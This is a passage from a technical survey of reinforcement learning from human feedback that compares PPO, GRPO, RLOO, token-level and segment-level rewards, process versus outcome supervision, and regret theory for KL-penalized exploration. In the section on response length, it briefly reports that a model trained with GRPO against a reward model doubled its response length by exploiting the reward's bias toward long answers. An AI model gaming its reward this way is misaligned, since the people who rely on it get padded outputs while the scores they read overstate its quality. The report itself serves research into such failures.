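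He and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose each token has a true reward that nobody can observe, and the response's score is the sum of those rewards. An update that uses only that score still equals the true policy gradient on average. The proof does not establish how many samples it takes for the noise to average out, and He and colleagues conjecture that PPO has the better baseline and may therefore beat GRPO and RLOO. The practical question is whether a baseline computed from the text so far removes enough noise to justify training a second large model.

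### The 2024 experiments

Ahmadian and colleagues expected bootstrapping to add error for little benefit, because a fine-tuned language model starts with so little randomness. They measured this in a Llama model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. After the first token of a response, the model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely next token and more than 90% on the top 16. With so few likely tokens at each step, they reasoned, updates are already fairly stable. In their PPO runs on Llama-7B, reward fell steadily as they increased bootstrapping by lowering $\lambda$ from 1.0 through 0.95 and 0.5 to 0. PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

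For the main test, they fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues. Within each setting, all methods that needed a reward model used the same one. GPT-4 compared each method's outputs with reference summaries for TL;DR and with the human-preferred responses for HH. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

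| Method | TL;DR | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with average-reward baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO with four samples beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. RLOO and PPO differ in several other ways, so these gaps may not be due to the single action. The methods in the two middle rows are more alike. The token-level policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping, so it still has a learned value function. REINFORCE beat it by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even the largest of these three differences could be chance.

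On HH with Llama, the 32.1-point gap between RLOO and PPO consists of 8.8 points between RLOO and REINFORCE, 3.0 between REINFORCE and the token-level policy gradient, and 20.3 between the token-level policy gradient and PPO. Most of the gap is therefore between two algorithms that both treat each token as an action. The experiments support the claim that one action per response is enough, since a value function as large as the policy did no better than a running average, but they give little reason to think that one action per response is better than treating each token as an action.

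Treating the whole response as one action also takes less memory and time. PPO keeps four models in memory (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function), while RLOO doesn't need the value function. In Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), a reimplementation of RLOO used 50–70% less GPU memory than PPO and ran two to three times as fast.

### Was PPO badly tuned?

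PPO's run on HH with Llama seems to have failed. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 39.1 for the token-level policy gradient. A reply that short is rarely the more helpful one. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried three learning rates for RLOO but only two for PPO.

Other researchers got much better results from PPO on the summarization task. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) listed more than 20 details that matter when reproducing OpenAI's summarization work, and their 2.8B and 6.9B Pythia models outperformed the 1.3B model OpenAI released. Hugging Face started from the same supervised and reward models and trained RLOO with two samples per prompt. Its 6.9B model won 78.7% of comparisons, more than Ahmadian and colleagues reported, yet Hugging Face described RLOO only as competitive with PPO. RLOO's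 ten-point advantage over PPO on TL;DR therefore seems to have depended on comparing it with a weak version of PPO.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, favored the simpler methods. It tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm, for more than 3,500 training runs in total. The runs fine-tuned 2B Gemma models on TL;DR and HH, and the paper measured how often the result beat the supervised model it started from. With a 7B judge, REINFORCE with a baseline won 69% on both tasks, GRPO 75% and 68%, and PPO 58% and 59%. Each figure comes from 200 prompts, and the judge was right about 70% of the time, so small differences mean little. But PPO trails REINFORCE by roughly ten points on both tasks. PPO's sweep covered the learning rate, the KL weight and the sampling temperature, but not $\lambda$.

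Evidence from maths problems with checkable answers suggests that omission matters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, compares PPO and GRPO on the MATH dataset. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open-source code, but nearly matched it at $\lambda = 1$. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, reports that PPO with $\lambda = 1$ trained stably in the Open-Reasoner-Zero project and clearly beat GRPO in the Logic-RL project. In *AgentArk* (2026), which differs from the setting here because it rewards intermediate reasoning steps, PPO beat GRPO in most tests, but by less than one percentage point.

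These results fit the algebra. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO is REINFORCE with a different baseline, apart from clipping and the KL terms, and the two perform similarly. At lower $\lambda$, PPO depends on the value function's predictions and does worse when they are poor. The criticism that PPO was badly tuned is therefore largely right about the headline numbers. It doesn't support the token-level view, though, because the better-tuned version was already in the table and did no better than REINFORCE. However, the preference evidence comes from short responses, about 60 tokens on HH. In a longer response, the expected reward can change more partway through, so good token-level values could help more.

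### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning

Samineni and colleagues go further, calling the usual token-level MDP degenerate because it reduces to a bandit. They argue that GRPO is then close to filtered supervised fine-tuning, in which a model generates answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest.

Their derivation starts from the full GRPO objective and simplifies it as follows:

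1. Drop the KL penalty, on the grounds that clipping already keeps the model near its previous version.
2. Assume that every importance weight lies inside the clipping range, so that clipping has no effect.
3. Take the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since it is the same for all of them.
4. Separate correct from incorrect responses. With rewards of 1 and 0, all correct responses to a question share one advantage $A^+$, and all incorrect ones share another, $A^-$.
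5. Pad every response to the same length, so that dividing by length only rescales the advantages.

For fresh responses, whose importance weights equal 1, the gradient is then proportional to

$$A^{+}\sum_{\text{correct}}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; A^{-}\sum_{\text{incorrect}}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. The second lowers the probability of incorrect answers, because $A^-$ is negative. If one answer in five is correct, $A^+ = 2$ and $A^- = -0.5$; if four in five are correct, $A^+ = 0.5$ and $A^- = -2$. GRPO therefore weights the rarer outcome more heavily.

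Samineni and colleagues tested the equivalence on two tasks with checkable answers. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems, and Countdown requires combining three or four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, sampling five responses per question. They compared GRPO with supervised variants that used correct answers only, incorrect answers only, or both with a fixed weight of 0.5.

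| Task and model | Accuracy before training | Approximate accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 0.6% | 65% |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 22.7% | 85% |
| Countdown, 0.5B | 4.5% | 45% |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 9.7% | 70% |

On GSM8K, all the methods reached about the same accuracy, even training that only made wrong answers less probable, so GSM8K is a weak test of the differences between them. On Countdown, training only on wrong answers fell far behind. Training only on correct answers did slightly better than GRPO with the smaller model and worse with the larger one, while training on both correct and wrong answers did about as well as GRPO. Each comparison used two random seeds.

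The result supports the response-level view, but "RL in name only" overstates it. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed dataset, whereas here the model generates new answers in every round, so its current behavior determines what it learns from next. The derivation shows that training a model to imitate its own correct answers is exactly REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, so one could equally conclude that filtered fine-tuning is reinforcement learning.

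Step 4 also fails with preference scores, because no line separates correct responses from incorrect ones and every response has its own advantage. The nearest equivalent is RAFT, which generates several responses and fine-tunes on the one with the highest score. In tests by Ahmadian and colleagues with two samples per prompt, RAFT's win rates were 72.1% on TL;DR, 37.7% on HH with Pythia and 58.4% on HH with Llama, which are 2.1, 9.9 and 3.8 points below RLOO. With four samples, the gaps were 4.7, 1.6 and 0.8 points. So when rewards are graded, training benefits somewhat from responses that a filter would discard.

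### Why responses get longer

Models often write longer answers as GRPO training proceeds, which DeepSeek and others took as a sign that the models were learning to reason. Samineni and colleagues attribute the added length to the equal division of credit among tokens, combined with GRPO's division by length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and it favors short correct answers over long ones. On Countdown with the 1.5B model, incorrect responses grew longer during training while correct ones stayed about the same length.

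Of the two ingredients, equal credit probably does not cause the bias, since the unbiased policy gradient also assigns equal credit when the only reward comes at the end. *Cliff* (2026) calculates that giving all tokens in a response the same advantage lengthens responses only when the correct ones are longer than the incorrect ones, in which case longer answers are more often right. The bias comes from the factor $1/|y_i|$, which the derivation of GRPO as filtered fine-tuning had removed by padding all responses to the same length.

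Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, made that diagnosis and proposed a correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It divides by a constant instead of the response's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. The advantage is then the reward minus the group average. Multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, this is exactly the advantage in RLOO, so correcting GRPO leads back to an estimator that treats the response as one action. In the example above, the Zuma answer is 0.75 below the group average, and 0.75 × 4/3 = 1.0.

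Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve maths problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made incorrect answers substantially shorter in later tests. This is better evidence than the Countdown curves, because incorrect answers can get longer even if GRPO is not at fault. As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong are the harder ones, which tend to draw long answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues offer this explanation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose answers averaged about 8,200 characters when incorrect and about 5,000 when correct.

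The same bias appears in token-level training. All five open-source PPO implementations examined divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not include this division. The bias therefore has little to do with whether a response is treated as one action or many.

Researchers disagree about how large the effect is. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers it minor in GRPO because the contributions of correct and incorrect responses roughly balance. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) instead attributes the early growth in response length on Countdown to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When almost every answer is wrong, this division can make advantages up to 20 times larger. In separate runs, the resulting push against wrong answers accounted for the extra length.

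All of these studies used checkable answers, so length alone did not raise the reward. A reward model, however, may score responses higher just for being long. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that GRPO training against a reward model doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and attributes the increase to the model exploiting the reward's bias towards length. Dr. GRPO cannot correct this kind of bias because it changes how the algorithm spreads the reward over tokens, not the reward itself.

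## The case for rewarding parts of a response

Giving every token in a response the same credit is correct on average, but it can take many samples to average out the noise. Crediting parts of the response separately reduces that noise. Whether this produces a better model depends on how accurate the finer credit is and what resources it takes to obtain.

### How noisy equal credit can be

Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each either 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the others. The reward equals one of them, say the 50th. The model has one adjustable number per token, a logit, and raising it makes a 1 more likely. At probability 1/2, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to logit $i$ is $y_i - \tfrac12$, so REINFORCE with a baseline of 1/2 changes that logit in proportion to

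$$\big(y_{50} - \tfrac12\big)\big(y_i - \tfrac12\big)$$

For the 50th token this is a square, so it always equals 1/4, which is the signal. For each of the other 99 tokens it is +1/4 or −1/4 at random. These random updates cancel out over many responses, but in a single response each is as large as the signal. Their variances add up to 99/16, which is 99 times the squared signal of 1/16. Averaging over $n$ responses divides this ratio by $n$, so it takes 99 responses to shrink the total noise to the size of the signal.

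Ahmadian and colleagues pointed out that a fine-tuned model is nearly certain of most tokens, so real responses contain less noise than this. If each of the other 99 tokens were a 1 with probability 0.99, the ratio would be about 4 instead of 99.

A perfect value function can remove all the noise. The expected reward is 1/2 until the model writes the 50th token, and from then on it equals that token. If each token's advantage is the change in value it causes, as in PPO with $\lambda = 0$, the 50th token gets +1/2 or −1/2 and every other token gets exactly 0. If the learner instead subtracts the value as a baseline, as in PPO with $\lambda = 1$, only the 50 tokens after the 50th get 0, and the 49 before it remain just as noisy.

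### What a value function costs, and how it fails

PPO has to learn its value function by training a second network to reduce the squared difference between the network's predictions and the reward each response received. For a 7B model, this network and its optimizer take up 112 GB of memory, according to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024).

A wrong prediction can do more harm than noise. Suppose the value function in the example predicts 0.8 whenever the tenth token is a 1, although nothing has been decided yet. If advantages are changes in value, the tenth token's advantage is 0.3 when it is a 1 and zero when it is a 0. Its logit then rises by 0.075 per update on average, almost a third of the true signal, and more samples don't help because the error is the same each time. If the same prediction were used as a baseline, it would add some noise but no bias. The parameter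 $\lambda$ controls this trade-off between bias and noise.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the accuracy of these predictions on maths problems with checkable answers. They estimated the true value at each reasoning step by sampling 256 continuations, then compared it with the prediction of PPO's value network. The share of predictions within 0.05 of this estimate started low and rose to only 65%. When the network had to pick the best of five sampled next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Yet its predictions explained 70–90% of the variance in rewards, which usually indicates a well-trained value function. A network may achieve that by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it judge the steps within one solution.

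### Sampling fresh completions

VinePPO replaces the value network with extra sampling. A language model can resume from any partial text, so one can estimate the value of that text by finishing it several times:

1. The model writes a solution, and the algorithm divides it into reasoning steps.
2. At each boundary between steps, the model writes $K$ new continuations. Their average reward is the estimated value of the text so far.
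3. Each step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets this number.
4. PPO updates the model on the original solution and discards the continuations.

These estimates are right on average for any $K$, but with the default $K = 9$ and a true success rate of one half, an estimate is typically off by about 0.17. The error is much smaller when the true rate is close to 0 or 1.

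Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a 1.1B and a 7B model on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both sets. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy with 9 times fewer updates for the small model and 2.8 times fewer for the large one, which made it 3.0 and 1.5 times as fast overall. PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, so this is good evidence that PPO's value network was limiting its performance.

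It is weaker evidence against giving every token the same credit. The speed-ups are relative to PPO, which also has to train a value network. All methods trained on the same number of solutions, but that count leaves out the continuations.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, counted the generated tokens. They trained small models on maths problems, cutting each solution at five places and sampling four continuations from each cut to assign credit to its parts. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates, but the continuations made up 91% of all the text generated. When both methods generated the same number of tokens, it made only 50 updates to GRPO's 584 and finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, the gap was 7.8 points, because generating text is faster than training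 on it. A variant closer to VinePPO trailed GRPO by only 1.1 points with equal time. These results don't directly contradict VinePPO's, because VinePPO used nine continuations per step and started from models already fine-tuned on the task.

They also measured how much progress an update can be expected to make, given its noise. Credit from continuations made updates 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO's. In the 100-token example, perfect credit would make a single-sample update 100 times as efficient. With a batch of 64 responses, the advantage falls to about 2.5 times, because averaging over the batch removes much of the noise.

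Singh and colleagues tested a simple value function, a regression that predicts success from the model's internal activations. With the same number of tokens, using the prediction as a baseline gained 0.7 points over GRPO, while using changes in the prediction made no clear difference (−0.4). But fitting the regression added almost a quarter to the training time, and both versions scored below GRPO when training time was equal.

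### Rewards for each token

Another approach is to construct a reward for every token before reinforcement learning begins. *DPO Meets PPO*, by Zhong, Shan and colleagues, gives a theoretical argument for this. In its setting, the vocabulary has $A$ tokens and responses have length $H$. Each token's reward is its log-probability under a very strong model, given the preceding tokens, and is never positive. The reward for a response is the sum of its token rewards. The best response is assumed to have a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$ under the strong model. A learner that sees only total rewards must try all $A^H$ responses. With token rewards, it can reject an opening as soon as its probability drops below $A^{-\xi}$, since no continuation can raise it, and needs at most $A^{\xi+1}$ responses. With two tokens, a length of 100 and $\xi = 10$, that is 2,048 responses instead of about $10^{30}$.

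The argument doesn't settle the matter for preference data, because it assumes that token rewards are supplied, and preference data doesn't include them. The learner that sees only totals is also unusually weak, since it infers nothing about one response from another. A second theorem in the paper covers token rewards learned from comparisons of complete responses, but it doesn't show that they need less data than a response-level reward.

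The practical algorithm, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), gets its token rewards from DPO:

1. Train a model with DPO on the human comparisons.
2. Let the policy write a response. Reward each token in proportion to the DPO model's log ratio, $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and subtract the usual KL penalty.
3. At the last token, add the score of an ordinary reward model.
4. Update the policy with PPO.

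Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers. The win rates below are adjusted for the judge's bias toward long or elaborately formatted answers. SimPO is another method that trains directly on comparisons.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
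| Supervised model | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO, rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, rewards moved to the end of the response | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO, total reset to the ordinary reward model's score | 27.5 | 19.2 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, and it matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. Because PPO used a different reward model, comparing two versions of RTO is more informative. Moving the same rewards to the end of the response lowered RTO's scores by 5.9 and 7.2 points respectively, so their placement mattered a great deal. The experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues suggested the opposite, although they compared equal credit with a learned value function, not with token rewards.

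### Rewards for segments and sentences

A single token may be too small a unit to judge. Llama 3.1's vocabulary includes fragments such as "cod" and "redd", whose contribution depends on what comes next. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore reward short segments. They start a new segment wherever the supervised model's prediction of the next token is unusually uncertain, on the theory that the words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. Their reward model scores each segment, and the response's score is the average, so they can train the reward model on ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. During PPO they adjust each segment's reward for its position in the response and divide it evenly among the segment's tokens. They report competitive gains over both whole-response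 and token-level rewards on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) reward individual tokens using the existing reward model, without training a new one. This model is a transformer, so it computes attention weights that determine how much each token contributes to its output. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes these weights from the last layer and gives each token a matching share of the final score, which requires almost no extra computation. They found that ABC made training faster and more stable.

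The most direct recent test on preference data is *S2T-RLHF*, from July 2026. It replaces each sentence of a response with alternatives and uses the resulting changes in the reward model's score to work out each sentence's share of the reward. A small network then divides that share among the sentence's tokens. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Gemma-2-9B trained this way on Anthropic's HH dialogues won about 53% of comparisons against PPO with a single reward per response and lost 36.5%. Against ABC it won 51.5% and lost 38%. *TGDPO* (2025), which builds token-level rewards into DPO, reports gains over the best competing method of up to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard.

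*S2T-RLHF* also argues that credit can be divided too finely. People judge sentences and claims, so dividing a noisy verdict among tokens may amplify the noise. At a high learning rate, training with token-level credit alone became unstable early on, while training with sentence-level credit was more stable. The evidence on final quality is mixed. Token-only credit ended with a higher training reward than sentence-only credit. GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method to the sentence-only version by a wider margin than to the token-only version, but a reward model used as a second judge showed the opposite.

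### The theorem that outcomes are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, challenge the idea that learning from whole-response rewards must need far more data. They compare outcome supervision, in which the learner sees the total reward of each recorded response, with process supervision, in which it sees a reward for every step. Their method turns the first kind of data into the second. It finds the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, fills them in, and passes the result to any algorithm that learns from step rewards. For $n$ responses of $H$ steps, the filled-in rewards misjudge the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ by at most about

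$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the learner considers. $C(\pi)$ measures coverage at the level of single steps: it is the largest ratio between the probability that $\pi$ reaches a state and takes a given action there and the probability that the data-collecting policy does so.

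Outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in $H$, if the true reward function belongs to $\mathcal{R}$, the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, one fixed policy collected all the data, and $C(\pi)$ is finite. A version of this result for comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model adds a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

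The 100-token example shows how this can be true even though equal credit is so noisy. Suppose a learning algorithm is given that the reward equals one of the 100 tokens, but not which one. Each random response rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, because their values differ from the reward. After ten responses, only 0.1 wrong candidates remain on average, so the ten total rewards are usually enough to identify the decisive token. REINFORCE instead makes one noisy update per response and doesn't search for a token that matches all the rewards so far. Jia and colleagues likewise suggest that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision comes from the algorithms and not from a lack of information in the data.

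The gains from process supervision could also be large even if they are only polynomial. The error bound contains $H^{3/2}$, so the number of responses it requires grows with $H^3$, a factor of a million for 100 steps. The number actually needed may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't rule out a large difference between process supervision and rewarding only whole responses. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives such a difference for checking chains of reasoning, where process supervision needs fewer examples by a factor of about $n/\ln n$ for $n$ steps, which is 6.7 at 20 steps and 21.7 at 100.

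Coverage is a more serious limitation for language models. The proof relies on different paths leading to the same state. If the learned totals are accurate for every mix of beginnings and endings that pass through a state, the errors in each part must be nearly constant. The totals then stay accurate when a new policy recombines the parts. In text, the state is everything written so far, so only one path leads to each state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step-level coverage then becomes coverage of complete responses. In the example, a policy that always writes one particular string has $C = 2^{100}$. If the state recorded only the position in the response, $C$ would be 2. Process supervision faces the same coverage problem in the worst case, so the comparison still holds, but neither guarantee is much use for a policy far from the data. The theorem also doesn't apply to PPO or GRPO,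 which keep generating new responses as the model changes, and Jia and colleagues leave that case open.

Labels from people who check each step can contain information that the outcome lacks. For instance, they can mark a mistake in a maths solution that still reaches the right answer. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on step labels were better at picking correct maths solutions out of 500 candidates than models trained on outcomes, whatever the amount of training data. Part of the gap came from flawed solutions that the outcome labels counted as correct. The gap narrowed but remained when a large model trained on step labels supplied the outcome labels.

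### Does inferred token credit add information?

Inferring token rewards from comparisons of complete responses adds no new evidence about what people prefer. Skalse and colleagues proved that such comparisons cannot determine how the reward divides among the tokens. The division comes from the model's earlier training and from the assumptions its designers built in. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) asks what a token-level reward contributes if the reward model and the policy share a starting point and training data.

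The last row of the table above suggests that it mostly redistributes the reward. In that run, Zhong and colleagues kept the DPO rewards on the tokens but subtracted their sum at the end, so each response's total reward was exactly what the ordinary reward model gave it. The results were about as good as RTO's, better on one benchmark and worse on the other.

Moving the reward can help because it gives the learner a better value function. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the sum of the DPO rewards so far, with $\Phi = 0$ for a finished response. PPO's one-step advantage is then

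$$r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is the same number PPO would compute from the original reward if its value function were $V + \Phi$. According to the token-level reading of DPO, $\Phi$ is an estimate of the best achievable value, up to a constant and a scaling factor. PPO therefore starts with a value function that DPO learned from the comparisons, instead of learning one from scratch. If the DPO model is wrong about a token, the error can bias the updates just as a poor value network would.

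Some methods change more than where the reward is placed. The reward model of Yin and colleagues averages over segments, but PPO maximizes the sum, so an extra segment can raise a response's total without raising its average. ABC keeps every response's total the same, and Chan and colleagues argue that the best policy therefore does not change. But their proof treats the rest of the response as already determined, whereas the share ABC gives to an early token depends on words the model has not yet written. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onward. If the 100th token decided the reward and attention fell evenly on all 100, that token would be credited with only 1% of the reward.

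Rewards based on continuations can also favor the wrong response. Suppose a first token "a" leads to a reward of 0.6 whatever follows, while "b" leads to a reward of 1 if followed by one particular token out of ten and 0 otherwise. A policy that chooses at random earns 0.6 on average after "a" and 0.1 after "b". If the learner adds up these expected rewards at each step, "a" scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the best response beginning with "b" scores only 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the learner prefers the worse response. Rewarding changes in value avoids this mistake, because the changes add up to the final reward minus a constant. More generally, Jia and colleagues prove that using any policy's advantage function as the step reward preserves the best policy, while using its Q-function may not.

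Sampling continuations, as VinePPO does, or replacing sentences, as *S2T-RLHF* does, produces information that the original score did not contain, because the reward function evaluates new text. Step labels also help on maths tasks. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) takes token credit from a model trained to judge whether each step is correct. The paper gives this as the reason its method outperforms two others, which infer credit from outcomes or from the policy itself. With preference data, however, the new evaluations come from the reward model, so they reveal more about how that model scores text but nothing more about the judgements of the people it imitates.

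## What bandit regret theory says about exploration

Credit assignment only helps with responses the model has already tried. The model also has to choose what to try, because it cannot learn to produce a good response if it never samples one. Bandit theory has long studied this problem, but its standard guarantees are useless for language because there are too many possible responses. Since 2024, several papers have shown that the KL penalty makes exploration much easier, partly because it lowers the standard the model has to meet.

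### Regret and optimism

Regret is a learner's total shortfall against the best policy over $T$ rounds:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy used in round $t$. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to $T$. If regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. If regret grows as $\log T$, the average loss shrinks almost as fast as $1/T$.

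The classic way to keep regret low is optimism. For each action, the learner computes an upper confidence bound (UCB), which is its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries the action more often. It then picks the action with the highest bound. With a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries, an action that averaged 0.6 over four tries scores 1.1, while one that averaged 0.7 over a hundred tries scores 0.8. The learner therefore tries the first action again. Either the action turns out to be good, or the learner finds out that it isn't and its bound falls. (The opposite rule, pessimism, subtracts the uncertainty to guard against errors in the reward model.)

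For $K$ unrelated actions with rewards between 0 and 1, the best achievable regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, as Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*. Regret with such rewards can never exceed $T$, and $\sqrt{KT}$ is smaller than $T$ only when there are more rounds than actions. The bound is therefore uninformative when each action is a whole response, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 200 give $50{,}000^{200}$, or about $10^{940}$, possible responses.

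### Replacing the number of responses

The bound is so large because it assumes that one response's reward reveals nothing about any other's. To avoid this, theorists assume that the true reward function $R^*$ belongs to a known class $\mathcal{R}$ of $N$ candidates. For example, the reward could be a weighted sum of $d$ features of the prompt and response, with unknown weights. Each rating then provides information about every response that shares those features. The resulting bounds depend on $\log N$ and a measure of how hard the class is to explore.

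The usual measure is the eluder dimension. It builds on the uncertainty about a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, given the responses tried so far:

$$U_t(x,y) = \sup_{R_1,R_2 \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{|R_1(x,y) - R_2(x,y)|}{\sqrt{\lambda + \sum_{i<t}\big(R_1(x_i,y_i) - R_2(x_i,y_i)\big)^2}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. Uncertainty is high when two candidates agree on all the past data but disagree about the new response. The eluder dimension is the largest possible value of $\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min(1, U_t^2)$ over any sequence of prompts and responses. In words, it counts how often new data can still surprise the learner. For a linear reward with $d$ features, it is about $d$, up to a logarithmic factor.

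A small class can still have a very large eluder dimension. Suppose exactly one of the $10^{940}$ responses earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The class has one candidate function per response, so $\log N$ is only about 2,164. But each wrong guess rules out only one candidate, so the eluder dimension is about $10^{940}$.

Some results rely on coverage instead. Jia and colleagues measured it for single steps; for complete responses, the coefficient compares the best policy with the reference model:

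$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A large coefficient means poor coverage. If the best policy writes some answer half the time and the reference model writes it once in a thousand attempts, the ratio of the two probabilities is 500. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) interpret the coefficient as the number of responses one must draw from the reference model before seeing a high reward by chance.

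### Why the penalty speeds up learning

Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee for the KL-penalized objective. According to Ji and colleagues, who compared earlier results, it needs about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ samples to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy when the reward has $d$ features. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data, as it does without a penalty.

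Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, showed that the penalty allows a better rate. Earlier proofs had discarded the KL terms and fallen back on ordinary bandit analysis. If we keep those terms, the loss from using an estimated reward $\hat R$ turns out to depend on the square of the error:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\hat R}) \le \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R - R^*)^2\big]$$

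Here $\pi_{\hat R}$ is the best policy for the estimated reward, and $\eta = 1/\beta$, so a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty.

For example, suppose a prompt has two responses that the reference model writes equally often. Their true rewards are 0.5 and 0.4, but the learner's estimates are swapped. Without a penalty, the learner always picks the worse response and loses 0.1. With $\eta = 1$, the best policy writes the better response 52.5% of the time, the learner writes it 47.5% of the time, and the loss is 0.005. Halving the gap between the rewards halves the loss without a penalty, but cuts the loss with one to a quarter.

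After $t$ rounds, the error in an estimated reward is typically about $1/\sqrt{t}$. Over $T$ rounds, errors of this size add up to about $\sqrt{T}$, and their squares add up to about $\log T$.

The 2024 algorithm collects data twice. It first draws about $\eta^2 D^2$ responses from the reference model and fits a reward. It then draws about $\eta/\epsilon$ more from the resulting policy and refits the reward on all the data. (Both numbers also contain a factor of $\log N$.) $D^2$, another coverage coefficient, compares the largest squared error on any single response with the average squared error on the reference model's responses. Halving $\epsilon$ now only doubles the second batch, and for small $\epsilon$ no algorithm can do better in general. Two rounds would also suit developers, because gathering human ratings while the model is changing is expensive. With comparisons instead of ratings,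 both batches grow by a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is the range of the rewards.

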